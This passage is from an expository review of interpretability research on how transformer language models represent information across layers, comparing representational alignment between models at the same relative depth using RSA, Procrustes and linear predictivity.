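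On this account, the middle layers hold the most abstract information because they come halfway through the process. They do no more work than the surrounding layers, and the second half carries out a new inference at every step. The theory would also explain why late layers have so little effect on later tokens in Llama, because other positions use the encoded information, while decoding at one position only helps predict the next token. But decoding in stages requires each late layer to use the result of the one before, and Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer hardly disturbs the layers above it. This fits averaging, or the one-step shortcut, better than a long sequence of decoding steps.

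### Different models at the same relative depth

If all models had the same profile, stretched to fit their number of layers, layers at the same relative depth should be comparable across models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 models this way, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It uses RSA, Procrustes and linear predictivity. Procrustes finds the best rotation or reflection from one model's activations to the other's, while linear predictivity allows any linear map. Both then correlate the mapped activations with the actual ones.

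Whether models appear to converge in the middle layers depends on the measure and on the sentences. Under RSA, agreement between models declined overall with depth, both for a broad sample of sentences and for every special set. Procrustes and linear predictivity rose through the middle layers for one special set, sentences with the same grammatical form but different words, and rose less for the broad sample. For paraphrases of one sentence, both measures started high and declined.

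The decline under RSA is compatible with the theory's peak in the middle layers. Doshi and colleagues compared sentences with no words in common, so similarity had to come from the shared upper levels. Wu and Khosla gave both models the same English sentences, so early layers could agree simply because they represented the same words. Scrambling the words for one model supports this explanation. It hardly reduced agreement in the first layer, but the loss grew through the middle of the network, as one would expect if the models increasingly represented how the words fit together.

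Negation also reduced agreement between models. When one model received "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and the other received "A person is riding the bicycle", agreement near the output fell from .43 to .18 under RSA. The loss was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle layers and shrank towards the end. Swapping who did what to whom made almost no difference at any depth, although it changes the meaning of a sentence just as much.

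On web text, the models agreed much more about which sentences were broadly alike than about which were most alike. Near the output, RSA was about .53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about .10 when Wu and Khosla restricted it to the 0.5% of the sample closest to each sentence.
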